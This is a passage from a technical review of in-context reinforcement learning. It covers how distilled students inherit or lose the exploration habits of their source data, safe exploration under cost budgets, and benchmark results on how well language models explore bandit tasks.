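*In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) weights the logged actions instead. One transformer estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more reward it brings than the source's usual behavior. A second transformer then imitates the logs, giving more weight to the better actions. Weighting, like filtering or skipping episodes, cannot supply an action that no log contains.

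### Learning histories without a learner

*Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) creates training logs without running a learning algorithm. It takes a policy that already works and replaces some of its actions with random ones. The share of random actions falls steadily from 100% to zero, so each log looks like a record of learning. In Dark Room and Key-to-Door, the policy was an oracle that knew where the goals were. Models trained on these logs learned to find new goals from context. The method replaces a learning algorithm's exploration with random noise, and the oracle adds knowledge that a real learner would have had to discover.

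In another experiment, the random share never reached zero, so the best policy in the logs earned only 40% of the optimal reward in Dark Room and 50% in Key-to-Door and Watermaze. The students did much better, with average rewards of 14.08 against that policy's 6.36 in Dark Room, 1.74 against 1.0 in Key-to-Door, and 0.92 against 0.52 in Watermaze.

A student that predicted the logs perfectly and sampled from its predictions would have kept the noise. The students may have lost it because random errors rarely change which action is most likely. If an oracle with five actions acts at random half the time, it still makes its intended move 60% of the time and each other move 10% of the time. A student that favours the most likely action therefore loses most of the noise. It might also continue the improvement shown in its context past the point where the logs stop. Either way, a student does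 not have to inherit purely random errors.

A lack of successful examples in the logs did carry over to the students. In Key-to-Door, Zisman and colleagues lowered the reward of the best logged policy from 50% of the maximum to 30% and then 15%, while keeping the amount of data, the number of goals and the pace of improvement the same. The students got steadily worse. At 30%, they still beat that policy but had trouble finding the door, and at 15%, they learned only to collect the key, because the logs contained too few visits to the door.

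The pace of improvement also mattered. Zisman and colleagues tried reducing the noise over periods of 200 to 10,000 episodes per goal, and 2,000 produced the best students. A faster reduction probably leaves too little exploration in the logs, while a slower one leaves hardly any visible improvement in the short stretch of log that a student reads. A slow source can therefore produce a weak student even if the student doesn't copy its slowness.

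*In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian, 2024) tests copying more simply, by changing only the order of the training episodes. The data came from a policy that knew the goal but made a wrong move with probability ε, which was redrawn for each episode. One AD student learned from the episodes in their original random order, and another learned from the same episodes sorted from highest ε to lowest. The table shows both students' average rewards in Dark Room, along with those of ICEE, the paper's own method.

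| Model | Episode 10 | Episode 30 | Episode 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD, random order | 3.74 | 4.51 | 4.03 |
| AD, sorted | 0.05 | 3.83 | 12.48 |
| ICEE | 8.15 | 12.37 | 13.61 |
| Policy that collected the data | 5.13 | 5.13 | 5.13 |

The student trained on unsorted episodes never improved much, because its logs showed no improvement. The student trained on sorted episodes ended with three times the reward but earned almost nothing in its tenth episode, because it had copied the poor start along with the progress. The policy that generated the data was equally good in both cases, so its quality cannot explain the difference.

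### Correcting for the habits of the source

ICEE, short for in-context exploration-exploitation, is meant to remove the habits of the policy that collected the data. The student learns to predict an action from the context and a desired result. During training, this is the result that actually followed, including whether the episode earned more than every earlier one. During use, the student always receives the instruction to beat the earlier episodes. If $R$ is the result, $o$ the current observation and $H$ the history, ordinary training leads to

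$$p(a \mid R, o, H) \propto p(R \mid a, o, H)\,\pi(a \mid o).$$

The first factor on the right measures how well action $a$ explains the result. The second is how often the collecting policy $\pi$ takes that action regardless of the result, and it introduces the policy's biases. Dai and colleagues cancel the second factor by multiplying each example's training loss by $1/(k\,\pi(a \mid o))$, where $k$ is the number of actions.

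For example, suppose the policy moves left with probability 2/3 and right with probability 1/10, and a high reward follows 20% of left moves and 60% of right moves. Among the moves that led to a high reward, left outnumbers right by about 2.2 to 1, so the uncorrected student prefers left. With five actions, the weights are 0.3 for left and 2 for right. After weighting, right outweighs left by 3 to 1, which matches the ratio of their success rates.

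Dai and colleagues tested the correction in a biased Dark Room, where the collecting policy moved left two thirds of the time regardless of the goal. In the test, all goals were on the right. The AD student trained on sorted episodes copied the bias and failed. ICEE, which includes the correction, clearly beat an otherwise identical student without it, but the two did about equally well in the three unbiased tasks. One would expect this pattern if the student inherits the bias.

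In a separate test, the models had to find the lowest of 1,024 values of an unknown function in as few tries as possible. ICEE did about as well as a standard statistical method, and the uncorrected version did noticeably worse.

The correction requires the probability of each logged action, which ordinary logs rarely include. It also fails for actions that the source never takes, because the logs contain no examples of them to weight more heavily. In the grid tasks, the policy that collected the data was given the goal, so ICEE's good results there do not come only from removing a bias.

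### Different targets and different contexts

A developer can use the same logs to learn the value of actions instead of correcting how a student imitates them. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, trained a student to estimate the total reward that follows each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. The method resembles the reward training described earlier, except that all the experience comes from old logs and each training target uses the student's highest estimate for the next step.

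The choice of target can greatly affect how a student explores. In the two-arm game, a perfect AD student trained on random pulls also pulls at random and earns 5.00. A perfect value learner trained on the same logs would learn that trying B first is worth more than starting with A. It would therefore explore Bayes-optimally, even though the logs came from random pulls.

Lin, Xiong and colleagues used linear bandits with ten arms and 200 rounds, and logs from either random choice or LinUCB. The value learner beat the imitator on both kinds of logs. When they mixed the two kinds in different proportions, the imitator's losses depended heavily on the share of LinUCB logs, while the value learner's changed little. What a student inherits therefore depends on the training target as well as the logs. However, a student trained to learn values can overrate actions that are missing from the logs.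 Lin, Xiong and colleagues took measures that reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) changes the contexts, using a variant of counterfactual teaching. The student acts first and then learns to predict, from its own attempts, the actions of an expert who knows the hidden facts. Suppose a goal is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. After the student has failed at one door, the expert goes to each of the other two equally often across tasks, so the student learns to choose between those two. Ruling out doors takes two attempts on average, compared with three for choosing at random each time.

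Across eleven kinds of task, this method earned about twice the reward of the alternatives for the same amount of exploration. The student cannot have copied its search from the expert, because the expert never searches. The student gets the information it lacks from the expert's labels and learns how to search from its own failures. As Poddar and colleagues point out, the resulting policy approximates posterior sampling, so like DPT it falls short of Bayes-optimal exploration.

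### Asking the student to explore

Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Behavioral Exploration*, made the amount of exploration an input to the student. They started from expert demonstrations without rewards. For each logged action, they picked other demonstrations as a made-up history and calculated how much of the environment this history and the rest of the current demonstration cover together. With a finite number of states, coverage is

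$$\mathrm{cov}(h) = \left(\sum_s \frac{1}{N(s;h) + \lambda}\right)^{-1},$$

where $N(s;h)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, and the constant $\lambda$ prevents division by zero. With two states and $\lambda = 1$, a history with one visit to the first state has a coverage of 0.67. Another visit there raises it to 0.75, and a visit to the other state raises it to 1. The student learns to predict the expert's action from the current state, the history and the coverage. During use, a high coverage value makes it favor expert actions that lead somewhere new.

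If experts go to one goal 95% of the time and to another 5% of the time, a plain imitator takes 20 attempts on average to try the rarer goal. A student that responds perfectly to a high coverage value tries it on the second attempt. In a simulated maze, the trained student reached hidden goals sooner than a plain imitator and four methods based on reinforcement learning, and it visited more of the maze when the coverage value was higher.

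Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine also tested a simulated robot arm on household tasks without telling it which task counted. The student needed a third to a half as many attempts as a plain imitator. Adding random noise to the imitator's actions helped a little here but hurt performance when the robot knew its task. Giving the imitator the history without a coverage value could also make it worse, so the history alone does not explain the student's improvement.

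The method removes the experts' preference for common behaviors but keeps their range of behaviors, so the student cannot explore outside that range. It is also designed to produce variety rather than reward, and a person has to choose the coverage value. The experiments provide little evidence about inherited exploration, because the demonstrators were not exploring.

### Varying the strength of one flaw

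None of these experiments varied the strength of one known flaw and measured how much of it the student showed. Dai and colleagues introduced a known flaw, but only at one strength. Zisman and colleagues, and Lin, Xiong and colleagues, tried several levels of data quality but measured rewards, which depend on many things besides exploration.

A simple version could use the two-arm game and a source that tries B in the first round with probability $p$. If the source tries B, it plays optimally from then on; otherwise it stays on A. Its expected total reward is $6 + 1.24p$. A perfect AD student would also try B first with probability $p$. For any $p$ above zero, a perfect DPT student would try B first 40% of the time, and a perfect value learner would always try it first, as long as it did not overrate actions missing from the logs. Plotting the student's rate of trying B first against the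 source's would show how much of the flaw the student had inherited.

Lowering $p$ also leaves fewer examples of B in the data, which could weaken the student for a different reason. To compensate, the experimenter would need ten times as many logs at $p = 0.1$ as at $p = 1$. In larger tasks, the source would need an adjustable flaw and no information hidden from the student. The teacher in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes close, since it has only the student's information and its quality is adjustable, but that setting changes how well it acts after its search, not the search itself.

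## Unsafe probing: experiments on tasks with costs

A learning history includes the source's early mistakes. If the source learned to steer a robot around obstacles, the first part of its log includes collisions, and AD trains the student to predict the moves that caused them as well as the careful ones that came later. In the tasks so far, a bad early choice only lost some reward, but on a real robot it could break something or hurt someone.

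*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) explains that safe exploration requires every intermediate policy to be safe, not only the final one. An ordinary learning history records these intermediate policies, and the early ones are often unsafe.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

In a constrained task, each step has a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 for stepping on an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Each episode also has a cost budget $\delta$. If $G(\tau_k)$ is the total reward in episode $k$ and $G_c(\tau_k)$ the total cost, the student should achieve

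$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] \le \delta \;\text{ for every } k.$$

This definition comes from *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). The budget applies to every episode, including the first, when the student has no information about the new task. Costs within the budget are allowed, so a student that hits an obstacle while searching may still be within the budget.

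The constraint applies to the mean cost across runs. With a budget of 5, a student that incurs a cost of 20 in one run out of ten and none in the others meets the constraint with a mean cost of 2, even though that one run exceeds the budget by 15. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker constraint that also averages over episodes, so low-cost later episodes can offset a high-cost first one.

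### Safe AD and its rivals

Moeini and colleagues adapted AD to constrained tasks, using PPO-Lagrangian as the source algorithm. This version of PPO subtracts a penalty for costs and adjusts the penalty's size during training. For the robot tasks, they set the source's cost limit to 0 and kept its whole training log, from costly exploration to behavior with almost no cost.

Their safe AD student takes as input the context, the reward still to come in the episode, and the cost still to come. In training, the last two values come from the completed log, and during use, a person sets them to the desired levels. This should let the student imitate the careful behavior in the logs, but it can also select for lucky episodes. Suppose an inexperienced agent takes a path that has a hidden obstacle in half the tasks. The logs with zero cost are those where the path was clear. A student given a target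 of zero cost may take the same path and hit the obstacle in half of new tasks.

Their own method, SCARED, uses no logs. Like RL², it trains a network on the reward it earns, but with a penalty for overspending:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k G(\tau_k)\right] - \lambda \sum_k \max\left(0,\; \mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta\right).$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises while the highest-cost episode exceeds the budget and falls when all episodes are below it. Episodes within the budget carry no penalty, so the penalty does not push the network to reduce their costs further. Moeini and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions, that any point where this process comes to rest is an optimal strategy that respects the budget, but they did not prove that training reaches such a point.

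The five benchmarks differ in what is hidden from the agent. SafeDarkRoom is a 9 × 9 Dark Room with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles. Two simulated robots, Point and Car, have to find a goal among hazards without any sensor that detects the goal or the hazards at a distance. Two running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, incur a cost when they exceed a hidden speed limit.

For the running robots, the test used new speed limits from the same range as in training. The other tests were meant to be harder. Moeini and colleagues argue that holding out random goals, as earlier Dark Room experiments did, only requires a student to interpolate between familiar goals. So they placed training goals and obstacles mostly near the center, where the agent starts, and test goals and obstacles mostly near the edge. A square at distance $d$ from the center had a weight of $e^{-0.5d}$ in training and $e^{0.5d}$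 in the test. This puts about 70% of training goals and about 23% of test goals within 3.2 squares of the center. The test layouts are therefore unusual compared with the training ones, but many training tasks also had distant goals.

As the context grew, SCARED earned more reward and incurred less cost on all five benchmarks. Safe AD also improved on both measures in SafeDarkRoom, but more slowly and by less. With Point and Car, its reward rose but its costs did not fall, and with Ant, its costs rose while its reward fell. With larger budgets, SCARED earned more reward, whereas safe AD's total reward in SafeDarkRoom tended to fall. Two other methods, which update their weights on each new task, also failed to reduce costs reliably while earning reward.

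Some of safe AD's failures were not dangerous, since an agent can easily keep costs low by not doing the task. In a later comparison in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the same student never incurred any cost with HalfCheetah, but its reward was negative in every episode. With Car, it reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

### Logs from noisy experts

In SafeDarkRoom, Moeini and colleagues also tried noise distillation, which replaces the learning algorithm with an expert whose actions become less random over the log. The student trained on these logs performed poorly on the edge layouts. They explain that the noise produces random moves rather than structured exploration, so the logs do not show how an agent learns to avoid obstacles.

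The expert's knowledge may be part of the problem, because an optimal expert avoids obstacles it has never touched, and the student can avoid only those it has discovered. The logs still contain a useful pattern, since the expert also avoids squares where a random move has led to a cost. But the random moves follow a fixed schedule regardless of what the agent has hit, so the logs contain no examples of an agent exploring more carefully after hitting an obstacle.

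This method worked in the ordinary Dark Room, where one reward reveals the whole task, but here each cost reveals only one of 25 obstacles. The experiment does not show whether the student learned to avoid obstacles only in central layouts or did not learn to avoid them at all. A test on new central layouts would have shown which.

### A teacher that searches within a budget

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, four of the same researchers replaced PPO-Lagrangian with a teacher they designed. The teacher searches until it receives its first reward or, in the speed tasks, its first cost. An expert policy then uses what the search found, within the remaining budget. The teacher receives only observations, rewards and costs that the student could also see, which the researchers checked by rerunning the teacher on recorded observations.

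In Dark Room, now a 13 × 13 grid with 50 obstacles, the searching teacher tries a new move with probability

$$0.1 + 0.9\,\min\left(\frac{B}{15},\, 1\right),$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget, and otherwise waits. With a budget of 15 it always tries a new move, and with 3 left it does so 28% of the time. After two waits in a row it has to try one, so even with nothing left it probes about every 2.7 steps. It never repeats a move that led to a cost. The running robots start slowly and speed up every 25 steps, as long as the budget covers another attempt. After the first cost, they return to the last safe speed and later try speeds in between. With Point and Car, the teacher visits a grid of points and makes wider detours around known hazards once it has spent more than half of its budget.

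The researchers compared logs in which every episode began with the maximum budget to logs with budgets drawn at random. The student trained on fixed budgets had never seen an episode that began with a small one. In Dark Room, its mean cost was about 0.8 higher than that of the student trained on varying budgets, it went over budget in 8.5 percentage points more episodes, and it earned less reward. This is consistent with the student having copied the bold search of a teacher with a large budget. But the fixed budgets also made the test less like the training, and the researchers did not test a teacher that ignores its budget. The pattern was less clear with Point and Car, where varying budgets nearly doubled the success rate but raised safe AD's costs for both.

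### Correcting the student during use

The same paper adds a correction called A-Lag, which makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. If $\pi(a)$ is the student's usual probability of action $a$ and $\hat{c}(a)$ its predicted immediate cost, the corrected probability is

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda \hat{c}(a)}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and changes after each episode:

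$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{G_c(\tau_k) - \delta}{B_{\max}},$$

within fixed limits, where $\eta$ is a step size and $B_{\max}$ the largest budget in training. In Dark Room, $\eta$ is 1 and $B_{\max}$ is 15. If the budget is 5 and the first episode costs 8, $\lambda$ rises to 0.2. Suppose that the student would choose a risky move 60% of the time and a safe one 40%, with predicted costs of 1 and 0. The correction lowers the chance of the risky move to about 55%, and at the maximum $\lambda$ of 1 it would be 36%. The first episode always runs without any correction, although this is when the student knows least about the hazards.

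The table compares A-Lag with safe AD, both trained on the new teacher's logs with varying budgets. Return is the average reward per episode over the last three episodes, and cost is the average over all episodes.

| Task | Return, safe AD | Return, A-Lag | Cost, safe AD | Cost, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 0.894 | 0.832 | 3.85 | 3.45 |
| Point | 0.173 | 0.164 | 10.04 | 9.69 |
| Car | 0.489 | 0.461 | 14.77 | 11.80 |
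| HalfCheetah | 206.7 | 218.5 | 3.70 | 3.59 |
| Ant | 350.9 | 286.4 | 5.55 | 4.08 |

A-Lag had a lower mean cost in all five tasks and a lower mean return in four. The cost differences for Point and HalfCheetah are small enough that the choice of test tasks could explain them. With other mixtures of training logs, A-Lag had the lower cost in only 16 of 25 cases.

The two students also came from separate training runs, which explains part of the difference. With the correction switched off, the A-Lag student's cost with Ant was 3.54, lower than the 4.08 with it on. On the same weights, the correction lowered the cost in four tasks and raised it only with Ant. It made episodes over budget less frequent in all five, though barely with Point.

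A method can go over budget less often than another but by more each time. On Ant, A-Lag went over about half as often as safe AD, but by about 12 each time instead of 6, so the average excess per episode was about the same. On HalfCheetah, A-Lag went over more often than safe AD but by less.

### Did the student copy its teacher's overspending?

The paper gives the share of the teacher's episodes that went over budget, which allows a rough comparison with the students. Half of the logs came from a strong expert and half from a weak one, so the table shows an average of the two.

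| Task | Teacher, training tasks | Safe AD, test tasks | A-Lag, test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 5% | 23% | 18% |
| Point | 19% | 14% | 14% |
| Car | 23% | 21% | 16% |
| HalfCheetah | 19% | 12% | 16% |
| Ant | 10% | 36% | 18% |

In Dark Room and with the Ant robot, safe AD exceeded the cost budget about four times as often as the teacher. Copying the teacher's search cannot explain this unless the same search is much riskier in the test tasks. With the other three robots, safe AD exceeded it less often than the teacher, but with Point it reached the goal in only 17% of its final episodes.

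Another experiment varied the share of logs from the strong expert, which overspends less. With Car, the teacher's over-budget rate is 33% with the weak expert and 13% with the strong one. The safe AD students went over budget in 26, 16, 17, 21 and 24% of episodes when the strong expert's share of the logs was 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. If they had simply copied the teacher's rate, theirs would have fallen steadily as that share rose. With HalfCheetah, the student trained only on the strong expert's logs overspent most often, although it also earned by far the most reward. The students inherited some of the expert's skill, but not its rate of overspending. This experiment doesn't directly test whether students copy probing, because the search stayed the same.

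The student's limited memory may explain some of its excess cost in Dark Room. The teacher is privileged in that it remembers every obstacle it has hit in all 50 episodes, while the student's context holds 100 steps, or little more than three episodes. The student can therefore hit an obstacle again ten episodes after discovering it.

### Three explanations for unsafe behavior

A student may run into hazards because it copied its source's probing, because it failed to generalise to new layouts, or because the hazards can't be detected without touching them. Better logs would help reduce copied probing, and more varied training tasks would help the student generalise, but neither can reveal this last kind of hazard.

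Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe an extreme case called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions has an unlimited reward and the other an unlimited loss, and nothing indicates which is which, so no agent can do better than guess. They also study agents that can always decline to act, for a reward of zero. If every situation is far from anything familiar, no method can guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, because declining may forgo a reward in every round and a single attempt may be catastrophic.

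Prior knowledge can make safe exploration possible. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, proved that an agent that knows one strictly safe policy can learn without violating any safety constraints, with probability as close to 1 as desired. For cases where such a policy exists but the agent does not know it, they proved only that the total violation can be kept bounded. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) also assumes that the agent knows a safe policy, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot reliably avoid every violation.

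Some hazards in the benchmarks are easier to foresee than others. A robot that incurs a cost at one speed can expect one at any higher speed, so it can speed up gradually to limit the cost. In Dark Room, finding an obstacle on one square barely helps an agent predict whether the next square has one. With 25 obstacles on the 79 squares other than the start and the goal, a randomly chosen new square holds one about 32% of the time. An agent that enters ten such squares will incur a cost of about 3 on average, however well it was trained, but with enough memory it can avoid hitting the same obstacle again.

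Moeini and colleagues' experiments show that some costs were avoidable. In SafeDarkRoom, SCARED learned to earn reward and avoid costs faster than safe AD on the same kind of layouts, so unforeseeable hazards cannot explain the whole difference. SCARED also incurred avoidable costs. Kwon and colleagues added a shield that predicts each action's future cost and makes the action less likely if that cost exceeds the remaining budget. In SafeDarkRoom, the shield raised the mean return from 0.62 to 0.90 and cut the mean cost from 1.66 to 0.87. But neither study can distinguish copied probing from poor generalisation in safe AD, because neither measured the source on the test layouts or the student on new central layouts.

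The shield experiments also show that a model can become unsafe without a source to copy. Kwon and colleagues trained the shielded networks with contexts covering about 20 episodes and ran them for 100. With Point, the mean cost rose from 1.7 in episode 20 to 11.5 in episode 100, and the success rate fell from 64% to 34%. The context never held more steps than in training, but the networks failed to generalise to a longer run. An AD student whose costs rise late in a run could be failing for the same reason.

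The two-phase teacher is better suited to detecting copied probing, because its search follows known rules that an experimenter can change. The comparison of fixed and varying budgets partly does so, but the teacher was not run on the test tasks. If it overspent there as often as the student, the cause would be the search they share or the hazards. If it overspent much less, the cause would be the student's generalisation or memory. Running both on new central layouts would isolate the effect of the shift to the edge, and counting first and repeated hits separately would show how much of the cost came from hazards the agent had already found.

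## Language models as explorers

A general-purpose language model learns mostly from text, with no particular exploration algorithm to imitate. It can still play a bandit game if each prompt describes the game and lists the results so far. The prompt serves as the context, and the weights stay fixed. Researchers have tested many such models without further training and have fine-tuned others on the choices of a known algorithm. Only the fine-tuned models can be compared with an algorithm they were trained to imitate.

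### GPT-4 on a five-armed bandit

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In their main bandit problem, the best of five arms gave a reward with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.4. The prompts described the task as either pressing buttons or choosing advertisements, and some hinted at the need to explore. They either listed every past result or summarized each arm's pulls and average reward. Some had the model reason in writing before answering, and the answer was either a single arm or a probability for each arm.

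Most games had 100 rounds, and the cost of running the models allowed only 10 or 20 games per prompt. With so few games, rewards are too noisy to show which player is better. With the most basic prompt, for example, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than UCB even though it stopped choosing the best arm in half of its games.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted suffix failures, the games in which a player never chooses the best arm again after a given round. For $N$ games of $T$ rounds, the rate is

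$$\mathrm{SuffFail}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{game } i \text{ has no pull of the best arm in rounds } t,\dots,T\right].$$

They also measured greedy frequency, the share of rounds in which a player picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. A third measure detects the opposite fault, failing to narrow down the choice. It is the least-pulled arm's share of all pulls, multiplied by the number of arms, so it equals 1 when a player pulls all arms equally often.

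| Player | Suffix failures from round 50 | Greedy frequency | Least-pulled arm (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 48% | 100% | 0.05 |
| UCB | 2% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, probabilities for each arm | 0% | 45% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and written reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0.33 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave up on the best arm (a "suffix failure") about as often as the greedy algorithm did, but only about half of its choices were greedy, a smaller share than UCB's. It tended to stay with one arm for many rounds, whether or not that arm had the highest average. A player can therefore explore too little without being strictly greedy. When GPT-4 gave probabilities instead of a single choice, it had no suffix failures but kept spreading its pulls over all the arms.

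The only combination of model and prompt that avoided both faults on this bandit was GPT-4 with a hint, a summary of the results and written reasoning. In a longer test of 40 games with 200 rounds each, it had suffix failures in 3% of games. Replacing the summary with the full list of results raised this to 12%, so part of GPT-4's trouble was probably keeping track of the results.

Greedy frequency also depends on how the context was produced. In a smaller experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave several players the same 30-round records and asked each for one more choice. UCB picked the arm with the highest average 84% of the time when the records came from random pulls, but only 55% when they came from Thompson sampling. GPT-3.5 with written reasoning picked it 50% and 58% of the time, respectively, so it looked less greedy than UCB on the random records and slightly greedier on the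 Thompson sampling records. A fairer comparison is the match rate, the share of decisions on which a student agrees with a reference algorithm given the same context.

### Later models, and comparisons with people

Language models also explored too little in later tests. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple strategies that explore first and exploit afterwards beat the language models on every task and at every budget. In a search for the highest point of a landscape, one small model often settled near a local peak and spent most of its remaining tries there.

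In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on bandits with 50 rounds. With ten arms, the smallest model tried only 40% of them on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. When the researchers made the models try every arm once at the start, the largest performed almost as well as UCB. Evidently it could make good use of results from all the arms but did not gather them on its own.

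Schmied and colleagues also found what they call a gap between knowing and doing. They asked the largest model to write out the UCB calculation before each choice, and the calculation identified the correct arm in 87% of cases. In those cases, the model chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the arm that looked best among those it had already tried.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) concludes instead that reasoning models try to explore but lack the ability to do it well. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. But the strength of their intention to explore did not correlate with how rare or novel their choices were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. All three correlations became positive when the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty.

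Some models have the opposite fault. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a fixed budget of noisy measurements in a simulated laboratory. Three used most of it to re-test candidates they had already measured. On an artificial set of candidates, one model relied too much on single readings, and all five made a worse final pick than a basic scripted strategy. A list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing, so some of the models may have re-tested old candidates because they failed to generate new ones.

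In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show it 50% of the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then has to name the 90% button. Presses earn nothing, so the player doesn't have to choose between exploring and earning. In some rounds, a few buttons are unavailable.

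The best possible player is right in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the experiment and the best model, GPT-5 mini, were each right in about 61%. To find out where the losses came from, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often each player would have been right had it drawn the best conclusion from the evidence it gathered. Several models with extended reasoning used their evidence at least as well as people did, but every model gathered worse evidence than people. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor evidence by only 3.0 points.

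Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. The models' fault was not over-exploitation, because the best way to gather evidence in this task is to press the available button most likely to be the special one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used two bandits for which earlier studies had recorded people's choices. They described every player with the formula

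$$P(a) \propto \exp\left\{\beta\left[Q_a + \varphi S_a + \rho\,\mathbf{1}(a \text{ was the last choice})\right]\right\},$$

where $Q_a$ is the estimated reward of arm $a$ and $S_a$ the uncertainty of that estimate. A low $\beta$ means more random choices, a positive $\varphi$ means a preference for uncertain arms, as in UCB, and a positive $\rho$ means a habit of repeating the last choice.

On a two-armed bandit with ten rounds, models that reasoned before answering preferred uncertain arms about as much as people did, and OpenAI's o3-mini preferred them more. On a four-armed bandit whose rewards drifted over 300 rounds, reasoning raised $\varphi$ in most of the models, but they still explored uncertain arms much less effectively than people. People had lower regret on this bandit than any of the models or the standard algorithms.

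### Why these tests cannot show inheritance

A general-purpose language model has no known source algorithm. Its training text may include textbook accounts of UCB, program code, and stories of people who chose well or badly, and developers often train it further on human ratings or reward. If such a model gives up on an arm too early, researchers have no source algorithm to run on the same bandit for comparison. Nobody has trained a second copy of the model on different text to see whether the fault disappears.

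The same behavior can have other causes. Training on reward alone produced it in RL², and a language model may also misread a long list of results or make arithmetic errors. With the same weights, GPT-4's suffix-failure rate ranged from 0 to 70% depending on the prompt, so it is hard to say which exploration rule the model would have inherited.

Schmied and colleagues describe the most specific link to training data so far, a tendency to repeat frequent actions that they call frequency bias. They repeated one action up to 100 times in the context. The smallest Gemma model then chose that action in 96% of cases even when its reward was low, while the largest did so in 14%. They suspect that the bias comes from learning to predict text, where something that has occurred often is likely to occur again. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training text.

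Language models learn from human writing and might pick up human habits from it, but as Guiomar and colleagues point out, a model that behaves like people does not necessarily use the same strategies. For example, the formula fitted by Zhang and colleagues also gives sensible values for UCB and Thompson sampling, although neither algorithm uses that formula internally.

### Fine-tuning on UCB's choices

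Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) applied AD to a language model in *EVOLvE*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict UCB's next choice in games written as text, where the arms were videos or clothes to recommend. Each training set contained 50 games from one kind of bandit. They tested the model on 16 kinds, with 30 games of each.

Their main measure was win rate, the share of a player's comparisons with other players in which it earned significantly more reward. Ties counted as losses, and most of the other players were versions of the same few models.

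| Player | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, no fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (a larger model), no fine-tuning | 45.5% |
| Flash, fine-tuned on UCB in an easy five-armed bandit | 54.5% |
| Flash, fine-tuned on UCB in a hard 20-armed bandit | 65.6% |
| UCB | 90.6% |

All the models in this table read the full list of past results. Fine-tuning on UCB more than doubled Flash's win rate and took it past the larger model, but it still did much worse than UCB itself. Flash learned much less when the training games and test prompts also included each arm's average and UCB bonus. Its win rate was then only 28.3%, even though it only had to add the two numbers for each arm and pick the arm with the largest sum. On a film recommendation task, by contrast, adding the same kind of information raised the win rate from 28.6% to 89.3%.

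These results do not show whether the student explored as much as UCB. Nie and colleagues measured how models spread their pulls across arms, but only for models without fine-tuning. For the fine-tuned model, they fitted a curve to its regret and found that the regret grew less than proportionally with the number of rounds. This suggests the model usually found a good arm, but the remaining gap to UCB could come from too little exploration, too much exploration, or errors.

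Schmied and colleagues also fine-tuned a Gemma model on 32,000 UCB games for each type of bandit. One version of the data contained only UCB's choices, and the other also contained its calculations in words. Models trained on either version had about the same regret as UCB.

However, the calculations in the training data use a bonus of $\sqrt{1/n_j}$, as did the UCB rule of Lin and colleagues. UCB with this bonus has a known flaw, which is that it can abandon the best arm. Schmied and colleagues compared regret over 50 rounds but did not count the student's suffix failures, so we don't know whether the student inherited the flaw.

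In the same study, training on reward made the smallest model explore more. The share of arms it tried rose from 40% to about half, and to 70% when the researchers added an extra reward of 1 for each new arm. Training can therefore increase or reduce exploration, depending on what is rewarded.

### Students that were greedier than UCB

*When Greedy Wins* examines the choices of such students more closely, using Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained on five-armed bandits. The arms' true averages and the noise in each reward each followed a bell curve with a variance of 1. Before each choice, the model read a summary of each arm's pulls and average reward, then reasoned in writing.

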